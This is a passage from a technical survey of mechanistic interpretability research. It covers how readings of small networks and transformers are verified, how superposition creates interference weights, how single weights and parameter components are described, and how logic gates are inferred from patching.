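When a reading can't be proved, one can still check each of its steps on a random sample of inputs. *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) proposes axioms that a reading should satisfy and applies them to a two-layer transformer. The transformer receives a logical formula such as "(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)" and predicts whether some choice of true and false values for its variables makes it true. The actual formulas have ten clauses and up to five variables, and the model is right on 99.76% of those in the test set.

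The researchers interpret the first layer as collecting the two parts of each clause at the position of the second part. They interpret the second layer as then evaluating the formula under different assignments of true and false to its five variables, which allow only 32 combinations. Attention patterns were enough to interpret the first layer, but the researchers had to fit decision trees to the model's behaviour to interpret the second.

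The axioms require two translations, one from activations to the reading's symbols and one from those symbols back to activations. Each axiom sets a limit ε on how often the reading and the network may differ.

| Axiom | What one runs | What must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reading from the input up to step i | The symbols and the network's translated activations at step i |
| 2 | Only step i of the reading, starting from the network's own translated activations | The same |
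| 3 | The reading up to step i, then the rest of the network | The output and the original network's output |
| 4 | The network with only step i replaced by the reading | The same |

Checking steps one at a time, as axioms 2 and 4 do, can miss errors that add up. If a reading has ten steps and each is wrong on a different 1% of inputs, every step passes a 1% limit, but the reading as a whole can be wrong on 10%. Palumbo and colleagues point out that a well-known earlier analysis of a network for modular addition gave evidence similar to what axioms 2 and 4 require, but none for axioms 1 and 3.

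The researchers report evidence that their reading satisfies all four axioms, which they consider necessary but perhaps not sufficient. The checks take little compute, but they give only a statistical estimate for one distribution of formulas. A reading that passed on all 80,000 formulas in the test sample could still be wrong on a few in every 100,000. The axioms also don't cover whether a person can understand the reading, which the researchers leave to judgement.

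### Asking a solver whether a program equals a circuit

If a reading takes the form of a short program, one can ask a solver to look for an input on which the program and the circuit disagree. *Symbolic Circuit Distillation* (2026), a project announced in January 2026, does this for circuits from the weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues:

1. It trains a tiny ReLU network to match the circuit exactly on all inputs in a limited set, typically sequences of 5 to 10 tokens from a small vocabulary.
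2. It searches for a Python program built from a few templates, such as counters and on/off toggles.
3. An SMT solver, which extends a SAT solver to arithmetic, either proves that the program and the tiny network agree on the whole set or returns an input on which they differ.

The solver never examines the circuit itself, so the result depends on the tiny network being an exact match.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) reports results for two programs obtained in this way. Both agreed with their circuits on all the examples used to find them. The solver proved that the bracket program matches its circuit on the limited set of inputs, but it refuted the quote program with a three-token input, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks. The circuit chose a single closing quotation mark, while the program chose a double one. The program's answer looks right, so the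 mismatch apparently comes from a mistake in the circuit that the program doesn't reproduce.

A proof that covers only a limited set of inputs can miss important failures. Gao and colleagues found that their bracket circuit averages over the text and fails on long lists. A program that counts brackets properly could match that circuit on every sequence of ten tokens and still describe it wrongly.

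Somani also checked circuits without a tiny network in between. In a model with about 8,000 parameters, he proved four properties of a quote circuit and a bracket circuit for all 128 inputs to each task. Each circuit gives the same answers as a reference program, ignores irrelevant changes to the input, needs each of its edges for at least one input, and keeps its answer when the final residual stream changes slightly. The last property covers infinitely many changes, so running examples could not prove it.

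Repeating this in a model the size of GPT-2 small was much harder. Somani looked for small circuits that gave the right answer on every prompt, then tested them on new prompts. One bracket circuit was right on all 256 prompts used to find it but on only 247 of 256 new ones. A later one was right on all 512 new prompts, but it included all 144 attention heads in the model. Two quote circuits were right on all 256 of their new prompts, but the final quote circuit was wrong on one of 512.

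He therefore changed the model by removing layer normalisation, replacing two attention heads with short programs that select tokens by identity and position, and adjusting only those programs' weights. The resulting quote circuit has three edges and runs from the token embedding through the first MLP layer and one of the two programs to the output. All four properties hold for a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, and the checks took 67 seconds.

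Without layer normalisation, the fourth property reduces to a formula like the one for the tolerance of a threshold gate. The answer cannot change as long as every entry of the final stream shifts by less than

(lead of the right answer's logit) / (sum of the absolute differences between the two answers' output weights)

The smallest value for any of the 1,280 prompts was 0.015.

Somani stresses that these proofs concern the modified model and the listed prompts. They do not show that the original model used this circuit. Before he replaced the two heads, he tested the model with both removed, and it still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly, so it had another route to the answer.

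### Two readings of how networks multiply permutations

A permutation rearranges a set of items. There are 120 permutations of five items, and performing one after another always gives a third, called their product. Small networks with one layer of ReLU neurons can learn to output the product xy, which means "first y, then x", for any two permutations. Each neuron computes

ReLU(l(x) + r(y))

where l(x) and r(y) are numbers fixed by the weights. It then multiplies the result by an output weight u(z) and adds it to the logit of each possible answer z.

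In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the networks multiply matrices. In mathematics, a representation assigns a matrix ρ(x) to every permutation x so that ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). In their account, the network looks up the matrices for x and y, multiplies them with its neurons, and scores each answer z by the sum of the diagonal entries of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹), where z⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes z. This sum is largest when z is the right answer.

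The researchers had evidence from both the weights and interventions. In their main network, two representations, one with 4 × 4 matrices and one with single numbers, accounted for more than 99.9% of the variation in the input weights. The scores predicted from these representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. When they removed the 4 × 4 product from the neurons' activations, the loss rose from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. But they did not work out how ReLU neurons multiply two 4 × 4 matrices. In the neurons that supposedly did this, the product explained only 11% of the variation in activations, while the two separate factors explained 77%.

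Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same architecture and task but came to a different conclusion. They noticed that l(x) and r(y) take only a few distinct values. A neuron gives the same value to all permutations in a coset, which is a set such as "all permutations that move 1 to 5". (In general, one gets a coset by multiplying every member of a smaller, self-contained group of permutations by the same permutation.)

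A neuron can help determine whether xy moves 1 to 5. Suppose y moves 1 to position k, and x moves position m to 5. The product then moves 1 to 5 exactly when k = m. Let v assign the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to positions 1 to 5, and let the neuron have l(x) = v(m) and r(y) = −v(k). Its sum, v(m) − v(k), is zero exactly when k = m. If the neuron is active, the product does not move 1 to 5, so the output weights can lower the score of every answer that does. The ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so other neurons have to cover the cases where v(m) < v(k).

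Stander and colleagues trained 228 networks on permutations of five or six items. More than 99% of the neurons fitted the coset pattern to some degree, and most of these fitted it almost perfectly. They also tested predictions from the account by intervening on the networks with five items:

| Change to the network | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Reverse the sign of l and r | 100% |
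| Reverse the sign of l only | 0% |
| Swap the weights for x and y | 1% |
| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 100% |

If all that matters is whether the sum is zero, reversing both signs should do no harm, and reversing only one should do severe harm. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value should help, because it keeps the negative sums that the ReLU discards, and the loss did fall. Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the single-number representation. They also showed that counting the cosets two permutations share produces scores that correlate with the scores Chughtai and colleagues predicted, so the match with the logits was not evidence for one account over the other.

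### What the weights settled

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both groups had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had treated the ReLU step as a black box. The coset account did not constrain the values enough. If v were 4, 3.99, 0, −2 and −4, the sum would still be zero only when k = m, but the neuron could hardly tell positions 1 and 2 apart. Stander and colleagues also left out the network's bias.

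Wu and colleagues found that the weights of different neurons are closely related. Their general formula uses representations, but for five items and the most common 4 × 4 representation it reduces to 25 neurons, one for each way of moving a position j to a position i, which all use the same five values v. Apart from scale, a neuron's output weight is −1 for answers that move j to i and +¼ for all other answers.

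This pattern makes it possible to prove that the network is always right. An answer z moves each of the five positions to some position, so exactly five neurons count against it.

- If z is the right answer, all five of these neurons have a sum of zero and are off.
- If z is wrong, at least one of the five sums is not zero, provided the values v all differ. But the five sums add up to zero, because each value of v appears once with a plus and once with a minus. At least one sum must therefore be positive, so that neuron is active and lowers the logit of z relative to the right answer.

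The argument is the same for all 14,400 pairs of permutations, so checking one pair is enough for a network that follows the pattern exactly. A real network follows it only approximately. Wu and colleagues therefore construct an idealised version of each network, calculate the right answer's lead over the others, and bound how far the real logits can be from the idealised ones. If the idealised lead is 5 and the differences in logits can change it by at most 3, the real network must be right.

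Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 networks trained on five items. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but about half got a guarantee of 0%. They examined the failures and found that many of these networks did depart from the pattern. The values v differed between neurons in some, and others lacked some of the 25 neurons. The average guarantee was 91.7% for the 55 networks with neither problem.

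All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier groups had described, so checking for those properties could not have shown that about half of the networks worked differently. Interventions didn't show it either. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which they knew the coset account was wrong, the effects were in the same direction as before.

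The proof based on the coset account guaranteed 0% for every network. This is weaker evidence against that account than it seems, because Wu and colleagues had to decide how to turn an informal description into a proof, and acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary. A low guarantee may only mean that nobody has found the right proof, so it counts against a reading less than a high guarantee counts in favor of one.

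The more detailed reading also explained why networks learn one of the two 4 × 4 representations of these permutations much more often than the other, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Wu and colleagues showed that a complete circuit for the more common one needs 25 neurons, compared with 100 for the other.

### When several readings pass the same test

The dispute over permutations ended with a reading that combined both accounts, but further work may not always leave a single reading. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that the researchers could list every candidate explanation. One network computes XOR perfectly with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers tested two common strategies for explaining such a network.

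One strategy is to find a circuit that gives the same outputs as the whole network, then assign logic gates to its neurons. This requires deciding which activations count as 0 and which as 1, and the gates must correctly predict each neuron's value from the values before it. Méloux and colleagues found many circuits that reproduced the network without error, and several valid sets of gates for a given circuit.

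The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for the neurons that carry its intermediate values. The match is perfect if changing a value in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as the corresponding change in the network. Only two algorithms for XOR were tested, and both matched the network perfectly, each in more than one place.

Checking all the weights would remove some of this ambiguity. If a network has two routes to the answer, as Somani's model did for quotation marks, either one can be mistaken for the whole circuit. A reading that must account for every large weight would have to include both.

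Checking more weights does not always settle which logic gate a neuron computes. For example, a network can compute XOR as h₁ − 2h₂, with hidden neurons h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The first neuron outputs the number of inputs that are on, which is 0, 1 or 2. If any positive activation counts as 1, the neuron computes OR. If only zero counts as 1, it computes NOR. Both labels are correct and describe the same activations, so further study of the weights cannot decide between them. The weights do rule out other labels. If only an activation of 2 counted as 1, both neurons would compute AND, and two AND signals are not enough to determine XOR.

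The experiments therefore show that more than one explanation can pass these tests. They don't show that all explanations are equally good, or how common this is in large networks. Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. One could accept any explanation that correctly predicts what the network does and how it responds to changes, or require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test.

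### Reading one part at a time

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) addresses the narrower problem of what one can learn by examining a single component. The paper studies transformers trained on sequences of correctly nested brackets of several types. The standard way to process such sequences is with a stack, a list that holds each opening bracket until it is closed, so one might expect the attention pattern to pick out the most recent unclosed bracket.

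The trained two-layer transformers typically had attention patterns that did not match a stack. To explain this, the paper proves that a two-layer transformer with a very simple first layer makes the best possible predictions at any length if and only if its second layer's attention meets a "balance" condition. Patterns that look nothing like a stack can also meet this condition.

An attention head can compute something useful even when its attention pattern looks uninformative. Suppose a head reads a sequence with one type of bracket, attends equally to every earlier token, and copies +1 from each opening bracket and −1 from each closing one. Its output is the number of unclosed brackets divided by the number of tokens, so it is positive exactly when a bracket is still open. If the head copied +1 from both opening and closing brackets, its attention pattern would be identical but its output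 would always be 1. One has to read the value and output weights together with the attention weights to know which of these the head computes.

The theorem therefore counts against conclusions drawn from one matrix or one attention pattern, but it does not show that a check of all the weights would fail. Training transformers to satisfy the balance condition more closely made them better at handling sequences longer than those they had trained on.

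## Weights shared by many features

Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, can create effective weights between unrelated features.

Suppose a network has to pass three features (French text, computer code and recipes) through two neurons. For simplicity, these neurons add up their inputs and apply no nonlinear function. French text sets the neurons' activations to (1, 0), code to (0, 1) and recipes to (0.6, 0.8), so French and recipes share the first neuron. To detect recipes, the next layer takes the dot product of the activations with (0.6, 0.8). A recipe gives 0.6×0.6 + 0.8×0.8 = 1, but French text also gives 1×0.6 + 0×0.8 = 0.6. French therefore has an effective weight of 0.6 to the recipe output, which is called an interference weight because nothing in the task connects the two.

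A bias of −0.8 followed by a ReLU removes most of the damage:

| Active features | Sum at the recipe output | After bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.6 | 0 |
| Code | 0.8 | 0 |
| Recipe | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| French and code | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The output is now positive for a recipe and zero for either of the other two features alone, though the recipe signal has shrunk from 1 to 0.2. French text and code together still produce a false signal three times as strong as the real one. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, these two occur together in about one in 10,000 inputs, so the error has little effect on the network's overall performance.

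If the columns of a matrix W are the feature directions and the next layer reads along the same directions, the effective weights between features are the entries of WᵀW. Each entry off the diagonal is the dot product of two feature directions. At most n directions can be mutually perpendicular in an n-dimensional space, so with more features than dimensions, some of these entries must be nonzero. Features can share neurons without interfering, however. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that neurons can respond to several features even when the feature directions are perpendicular. With the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), for example, both neurons respond to both features, but the effective weight between the features is zero.

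### Interference weights in trained networks

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reproduce them. The right effective weights for this task are positive from each feature to itself and zero between different features. The trained networks also had many interference weights, which are nonzero weights between different features. In two networks trained from different random starts, the weights from features to themselves were clearly positive, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other.

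The researchers consider two definitions of an interference weight. The first compares the actual weights with the ideal weights that the network approximates. Under the second, an effective weight is interference if removing it alone does not raise the loss. In a harder version of the task, 128 features share 16 dimensions and the network has to reproduce a random set of connections between them. Real and interference weights then overlap in size, so no size cutoff separates them. Measuring the loss for every weight takes too much compute in a large model, since ten million features have 10¹⁴ pairs. The researchers therefore also tested scores that need less compute, such as the average size of a weight's effect.

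Olah and colleagues call the note "very preliminary" and ask readers to have low confidence in all its claims. They think interference weights probably matter much less than real ones for judging whether a model is aligned, but they are not fully convinced. Interference weights do affect the network's output, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to produce a mistake.

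In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured such weights in a trained transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder and multiplied out the matrices, which gave about 331 million effective weights. On the direct path from the token "IN" to the output, the largest weight makes "utions" more likely as the next token. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make the predictions worse. It does little harm because other paths outweigh it, and its effect on the output probabilities is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective weights from "IN".

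For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were also among the most useful, but for a feature that responds to line breaks in code, they were misleading. The line-break feature's largest positive weights come from token positions. Position also affects the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel, leaving at most about 30% of what the feature needs to activate. The line-break token itself has only a weak positive weight. Attention to earlier code excites the feature, and strong negative weights from other whitespace tokens keep it off at those tokens. Reading only the largest positive weights would suggest that the feature depends on where a token is, and would miss both parts of this mechanism.

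Turner and colleagues found that removing the 70% of effective weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01. However, nearly half the weights in a random sample lowered the loss on average. Even without any interference weights, this tiny model would have tens of millions of effective weights to interpret. The researchers conclude that filtering is not enough and that a readable description needs better units than tokens and transcoder features.

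### An AND gate that no neuron computes

Superposition can also spread a logic gate over many neurons. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks to output the AND of each of the 4,950 pairs of 100 on/off inputs, with three inputs on at a time. A network with one neuron per pair could do this exactly, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals x₁ AND x₂. But the standard network in the experiments has only 1,000 neurons, followed by an output layer that takes weighted sums of their activations.

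Training produced neurons whose input weights take only two values, one positive and one negative, in a pattern that looks random. Typical values are 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any given pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four classes:

| Class | Weight from x₁ | Weight from x₂ | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 56% |
| B1 | 0.1 | −0.25 | 19% |
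| B2 | −0.25 | 0.1 | 19% |
| C | −0.25 | −0.25 | 6% |

With a bias of 0.05, and ignoring the other 98 inputs for now, the activations in each class are:

| Class | Neither input on | Only x₁ on | Only x₂ on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Combined as 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

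For instance, if only x₂ is on, a B2 neuron outputs 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15. A B1 neuron's sum is 0.05 − 0.25 = −0.2, so it outputs 0.

The last row is x₁ AND x₂, but none of the four classes is an AND gate. If we count any positive activation as on, A is always on, B1 computes NOT x₂, B2 computes NOT x₁, and C is on only when both inputs are off. The combination starts with all cases, then subtracts those where x₁ is off and those where x₂ is off. This subtracts the case where both are off twice, so the combination adds it back once, leaving only the case where both are on.

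The other inputs add noise. When x₁ and x₂ are both on, one other input is also on. It adds 0.1 to three quarters of the neurons and subtracts 0.25 from the rest. The average activation in class A is then about 0.26, and the formula gives 1.05 instead of 1. In the other three cases, the expected result is still 0. But class C has only about 60 neurons, so its average can differ noticeably from the expected value. With these round numbers, an output for a pair with both inputs off is typically wrong by about 0.12. Four times as many neurons would halve this error.

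A neuron can belong to class A for one pair and class C for another, and every neuron contributes to all 4,950 outputs. Different output weights would also make the same neurons compute different gates. For example, (20/3)(B1 + B2 − 2C) gives XOR. So the input weights alone do not determine which gate the network computes for a pair, and a structural test has to include the output weights.

The trained networks used the shared circuit even when they had enough neurons to give every pair of inputs its own. Newgas suggests that one reason is the penalty on large weights during training, which favours spreading a computation over many neurons. The circuit depends on few inputs being on at once. With ten or more on, some networks instead learned to output roughly 0.4(x₁ + x₂), which is a scaled sum of the two inputs rather than their AND.

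In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues had already proved that a layer can compute all these ANDs with far fewer neurons than pairs. In their main construction, each neuron has a weight of 1 from a random subset of the inputs, a weight of 0 from the rest and a bias of −1, so it activates when at least two inputs in its subset are on. Averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to both inputs in a pair gives the AND of that pair. For a fixed error and a fixed number of active inputs, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of inputs.

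The share of nonzero weights in this construction is log²m/√d, for m inputs and d neurons, which becomes small in very large networks. For 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons it is about 0.67, so the construction would not be sparse at that size. Newgas estimates that the learned circuit makes smaller errors than this construction when few enough inputs are on. But the estimate describes how errors scale as networks grow, and it relies on approximations that Newgas has not proved.

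Another theorem by Hänni and colleagues, about a layer with random, untrained weights, is closer to the learned circuit. To get the AND of two inputs, one adds the neurons whose weights from both inputs have the same sign and subtracts those whose weights have opposite signs. This is again A + C − B1 − B2. Newgas's experiments agree with the theorem, since the output weights formed a similar pattern when the first layer stayed frozen at random values and only the output layer learned.

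An AND can be calculated even from an untrained layer's activations, so being able to calculate one is weak evidence that the network uses it. Hänni and colleagues therefore warn about linear probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a concept in a network's activations. A probe may detect a concept that the network's later computation doesn't use. Stronger evidence would be a later component whose weights add classes A and C and subtract B1 and B2.

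Superposition saves fewer neurons when a network computes features than when it stores them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) shows how to compute pairwise ANDs of features in superposition with a number of neurons that grows roughly as the square root of the number of features. Storing the features can take a number of neurons that grows only as the logarithm of the number of features.

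### Reading formulas from the signs of weights

In Newgas's networks, every pair of inputs matters equally. When only certain pairs matter, the weights can reveal which ones. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, recovered whole logical formulas from weights without running the networks. In their main example, a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output learned a formula with eight clauses,

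(x₃ AND x₁₁) OR (x₉ AND x₁₃) OR …

in which each input appears once.

The two inputs of a clause excite the same group of neurons, which Adler and colleagues call a feature channel code. For example, x₃ and x₁₁ both have positive weights to neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, which also have positive weights to the output. Each of these neurons has a negative bias, so it computes a rough AND. The groups overlap, and neuron 4 belongs to four of them, so inputs from different clauses also produce some signal. However, x₃ and x₄, which are in different clauses, share only neurons 0 and 4.

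Neurons with negative output weights cancel much of this false signal. One of them, neuron 3, has positive weights from both x₃ and x₄, so it lowers the output when both are on. Its weights from the correct pair, x₃ and x₁₁, have opposite signs, so it stays mostly inactive when those two are on.

To recover the formula, Adler and colleagues took the absolute values of the input weights and matched each input with the one whose weights correlated most strongly with its own. They tested this on ten random formulas for each combination of network size and amount of training data. Once a network had seen enough data to make few errors, the method almost always recovered the entire formula, though it assumes that the formula consists of pairs.

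The biases differ between AND and OR as the inequalities for threshold gates require. Among neurons with positive output weights, the average bias was −0.61 for formulas like the one above and 0.008 for a plain OR of all the inputs.

Adler and colleagues also trained networks on the reverse kind of formula, an AND of ORs such as (x₃ OR x₁₁) AND (x₉ OR x₁₂) AND …, and expected the hidden neurons to compute the ORs. Instead, most hidden neurons detected clauses with both inputs off, and their negative output weights pushed the answer towards "false". This method computes the same function, because an AND of ORs is false exactly when both inputs of some clause are off. An auditor who looked only for OR neurons would have missed the working circuit.

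The main results concern networks with one hidden layer and on/off inputs of known meaning. Adler and colleagues describe their work on deeper networks as limited and preliminary. Reading only the signs of the weights also ignores their sizes, which can decide whether a circuit computes OR or XOR, as in the simplified dog-head circuit. A network of a given size can also hold only a limited number of codes. With four-input clauses, errors on the training data began to appear when there were as many clauses as hidden neurons.

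### Describing one weight at a time

Training a model with few nonzero weights, as Gao and colleagues did, leaves less room for features to share weights. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked how many of the remaining weights have a function that a short rule can describe. They studied MLP weights in four models: a sparse model of Python code from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture that Drori (2026) trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text.

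The method has four steps:

1. It sets one weight to zero and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change at each position in a text. It keeps the positions that account for 90% of the total change.
2. A language model reads these positions, with eight tokens of context on either side, and writes up to 100 short Python functions. Each function is a guess about where the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".
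3. It scores each function with two further ablations. One removes the weight everywhere except where the function is true, and the other removes it everywhere except where the function is false.
4. It keeps the best function and scores it again on new text.

Suppose that removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only where the function is true reduces the rise to 0.0001, which recovers 90% of the effect. Restoring it only where the function is false reduces the rise to 0.0008, which recovers 20%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A weight passes if its score is at least 0.75.

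A function that is always true would recover the whole effect without explaining anything, so the method rejects functions that are true at more than half of all positions. With this limit, a function that is true at random positions would score at most about 0.5, because it recovers a share of the effect roughly equal to the share of positions where it is true.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored each function on ten separate pieces of new text. A weight counts as robustly interpretable only if its average score is reliably above the threshold. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that met this criterion.

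| Model | Same text | One new text | Robust over ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Simple stories, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Simple stories, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

(The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for the sparse models, which does not match these rates.)

The two models trained on stories are the fairest to compare, because they share their architecture and training text. Part of the gap may arise because weights with tiny effects are hard to measure and more common in dense models. But the sparse models also did better among weights of similar impact. In both sparse models, about a quarter of the high-impact weights were robustly interpretable.

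Describing weights separately can reveal structure that a neuron's activation does not show. One neuron in the sparse story model appears to detect verbs of speech, such as "whispered". Of its 20 most influential input weights, six respond to such verbs, three negative ones respond to words like "thought" and "believed", and seven respond to punctuation. Some of these descriptions did not pass the test individually, so the account of the separate weights is less certain than the neuron's main function.

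The score measures when a weight matters but not what effect it has, so two weights that matter at the same tokens could have opposite effects and receive the same description. Before using a description in a circuit claim, one would still have to identify the components the weight connects and check its sign. The method also removes one weight at a time, so it can miss a weight whose function others can take over.

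The functions can test only nearby tokens, so they cannot express properties like "refers to a person". The amount of context matters even for simple circuits. For a weight in the quotation-mark circuit, the best function scored −0.98 when functions could use only the current token, and 0.83 when they could also use the eight preceding tokens. Rates at the 0.75 threshold differed by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the functions, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The new texts came from the same kind of source as the original one, so the results do not show whether the descriptions apply to unusual inputs.

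### Splitting the weights into components

Since so few single weights in dense models have a clear function, some researchers look for better units. In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, which writes all of a network's weights as a sum of learned components. According to Turner and colleagues, training encourages the components to add up to the original weights, only a few to be active on any given input, and each to be simple, meaning that it involves few matrices and has low rank. A component of rank one responds to a single input direction and produces a single output direction.

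The requirement that the components add up to the weights leaves many possible answers. Take the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). Both of these splits consist of two rank-one components:

| Split | First component, rows | Second component, rows |
|---|---|---|
| By sum and difference | (2, 2), (2, 2) | (1, −1), (−1, 1) |
| By output | (3, 1), (0, 0) | (0, 0), (1, 3) |

If the network only receives the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), the split by sum and difference needs one component per input, because the other outputs zero. The split by output needs both components for each input, so the objective favours the split by sum and difference. With the inputs (1, −3) and (3, −1), the objective favours the split by output. The weights are identical in both cases, so the components reflect the data as well as the weights.

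Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, which Bushnaq and colleagues published later in 2025, splits a network's weights into rank-one components and uses random ablations to estimate how much each one matters. It requires that the components an input does not need can be removed in any combination without changing the result. Goodfire, an interpretability company working on a later version of the method, argues that this requirement should prevent feature splitting, where a method divides one feature among several units. Goodfire also points out that the same procedure works on attention and MLP layers, which has been difficult for methods based on activations.

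Most of the evidence comes from small networks built to have a known mechanism. Earlier work that Goodfire cites found the induction heads in a transformer trained on a simplified induction task. Braun and colleagues tested networks with too few neurons for their task, but Newgas notes that they did not find a formula for how those networks compute. Follow-up work has extended the approach to small language models. The largest one Turner and colleagues name is GPT-2.

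Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim worry that a learned decomposition may reflect its own objective more than the model's computation. They avoid this problem by studying the trained weights directly, but this works only for sparse models. Success on a known toy circuit is limited evidence that a decomposition method works, since researchers may have chosen the circuit because it consists of simple parts that are rarely active together. For a language model, there is no known correct decomposition to compare the result with.

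Olah and colleagues question whether the weights of different circuits add up to the network's weights. In their example, a network has to double two features but has only one dimension to store them in. It stores one feature as a positive number and the other as a negative number, so a single weight of 2 doubles both. If each feature had its own circuit with a weight of 2 and the circuits added up, the shared weight would be 4 rather than 2. One could treat the shared weight as a single component, but this becomes less natural when features share only some of their weights.

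Components in one layer affect those in later layers through the residual stream, so Turner and colleagues expect the effective weights between components to include the same kinds of accidental connections (interference) as those between features.

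## Inferring logic gates from interventions

Researchers can also assign gate labels without looking at the weights, by patching a component's inputs and measuring how its output changes. Such a label describes how the network responds to particular changes, but not which weights and biases produce the response.

### Why the direction of patching matters

Suppose a receiver C takes input from two senders, A and B. Both senders are on (1) for the clean prompt and off (0) for the corrupted prompt. Noising A sets it to its corrupted value during the clean run, and denoising A sets it to its clean value during the corrupted run. The table shows C's value in each case.

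| How C combines A and B | Clean run | Noising A | Corrupted run | Denoising A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A + B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If C computes A AND B, noising either sender switches C off, so noising reveals both. Denoising only one sender leaves C off because the other is still off. If C computes A OR B, noising only one sender has no effect because the other keeps C on, but denoising either one switches C on. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that noising works better for AND and denoising works better for OR. If C computes a sum, noising and denoising each reveal both senders.

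### AND, OR and ADDER gates in GPT-2 small

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025; not the group that studied vision transformers) based a labelling method on this difference. In their AND gate, the receiver affects the output only if all its senders are present, while in their OR gate, any one sender is enough. In an ADDER gate, each sender contributes independently. AND and OR gates have at least two senders, but an ADDER gate can have one.

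To label the edges, they search for a circuit twice, once by noising and once by denoising, and compare the results:

- An edge found only by noising belongs to an AND gate.
- An edge found only by denoising belongs to an OR gate.
- An edge found by both belongs to an ADDER gate.

A faithful circuit can be incomplete because it can leave out some OR edges. To reproduce the model's behaviour, it needs every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. A complete circuit, which Chen and colleagues define as the one whose deletion does the most damage, needs every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate.

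Noising finds different edges in an OR gate depending on the search method. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, which works backwards from the output, removing one edge at a time and putting it back only if its removal changes the output by more than a set threshold. In an OR gate with two senders, ACDC removes the first sender's edge it tests, because the other sender keeps the gate on. It then has to keep the remaining edge. EAP uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect while all the other edges are in place, so it misses both. EdgePruning learns a mask over all the edges at once and keeps one of the two, depending on the mask's starting values. Chen and colleagues confirmed these results in a one-layer transformer with hand-set gates.

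They do not discuss the problem this creates for the labelling rule. When ACDC keeps one edge of an OR gate under noising, that edge appears in both circuits and gets the label ADDER. The same happens to one edge of an AND gate under denoising. EAP avoids the problem because it misses these edges altogether.

To test the labels, Chen and colleagues removed one or two edges into the same receiver in GPT-2 small, on the indirect object task. They did this 30 times per receiver and measured the change in KL divergence, which is how far the output probabilities are from the original ones. For AND gates, removing two edges had about the same effect as removing one. For OR gates, removing one edge had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two edges had a much larger effect than removing one. The OR result is weak evidence because the rule selects OR edges for having little effect when noised.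 Comparing the removal of one and two edges is a better test of the AND and ADDER labels, since the rule does not use pairs of edges.

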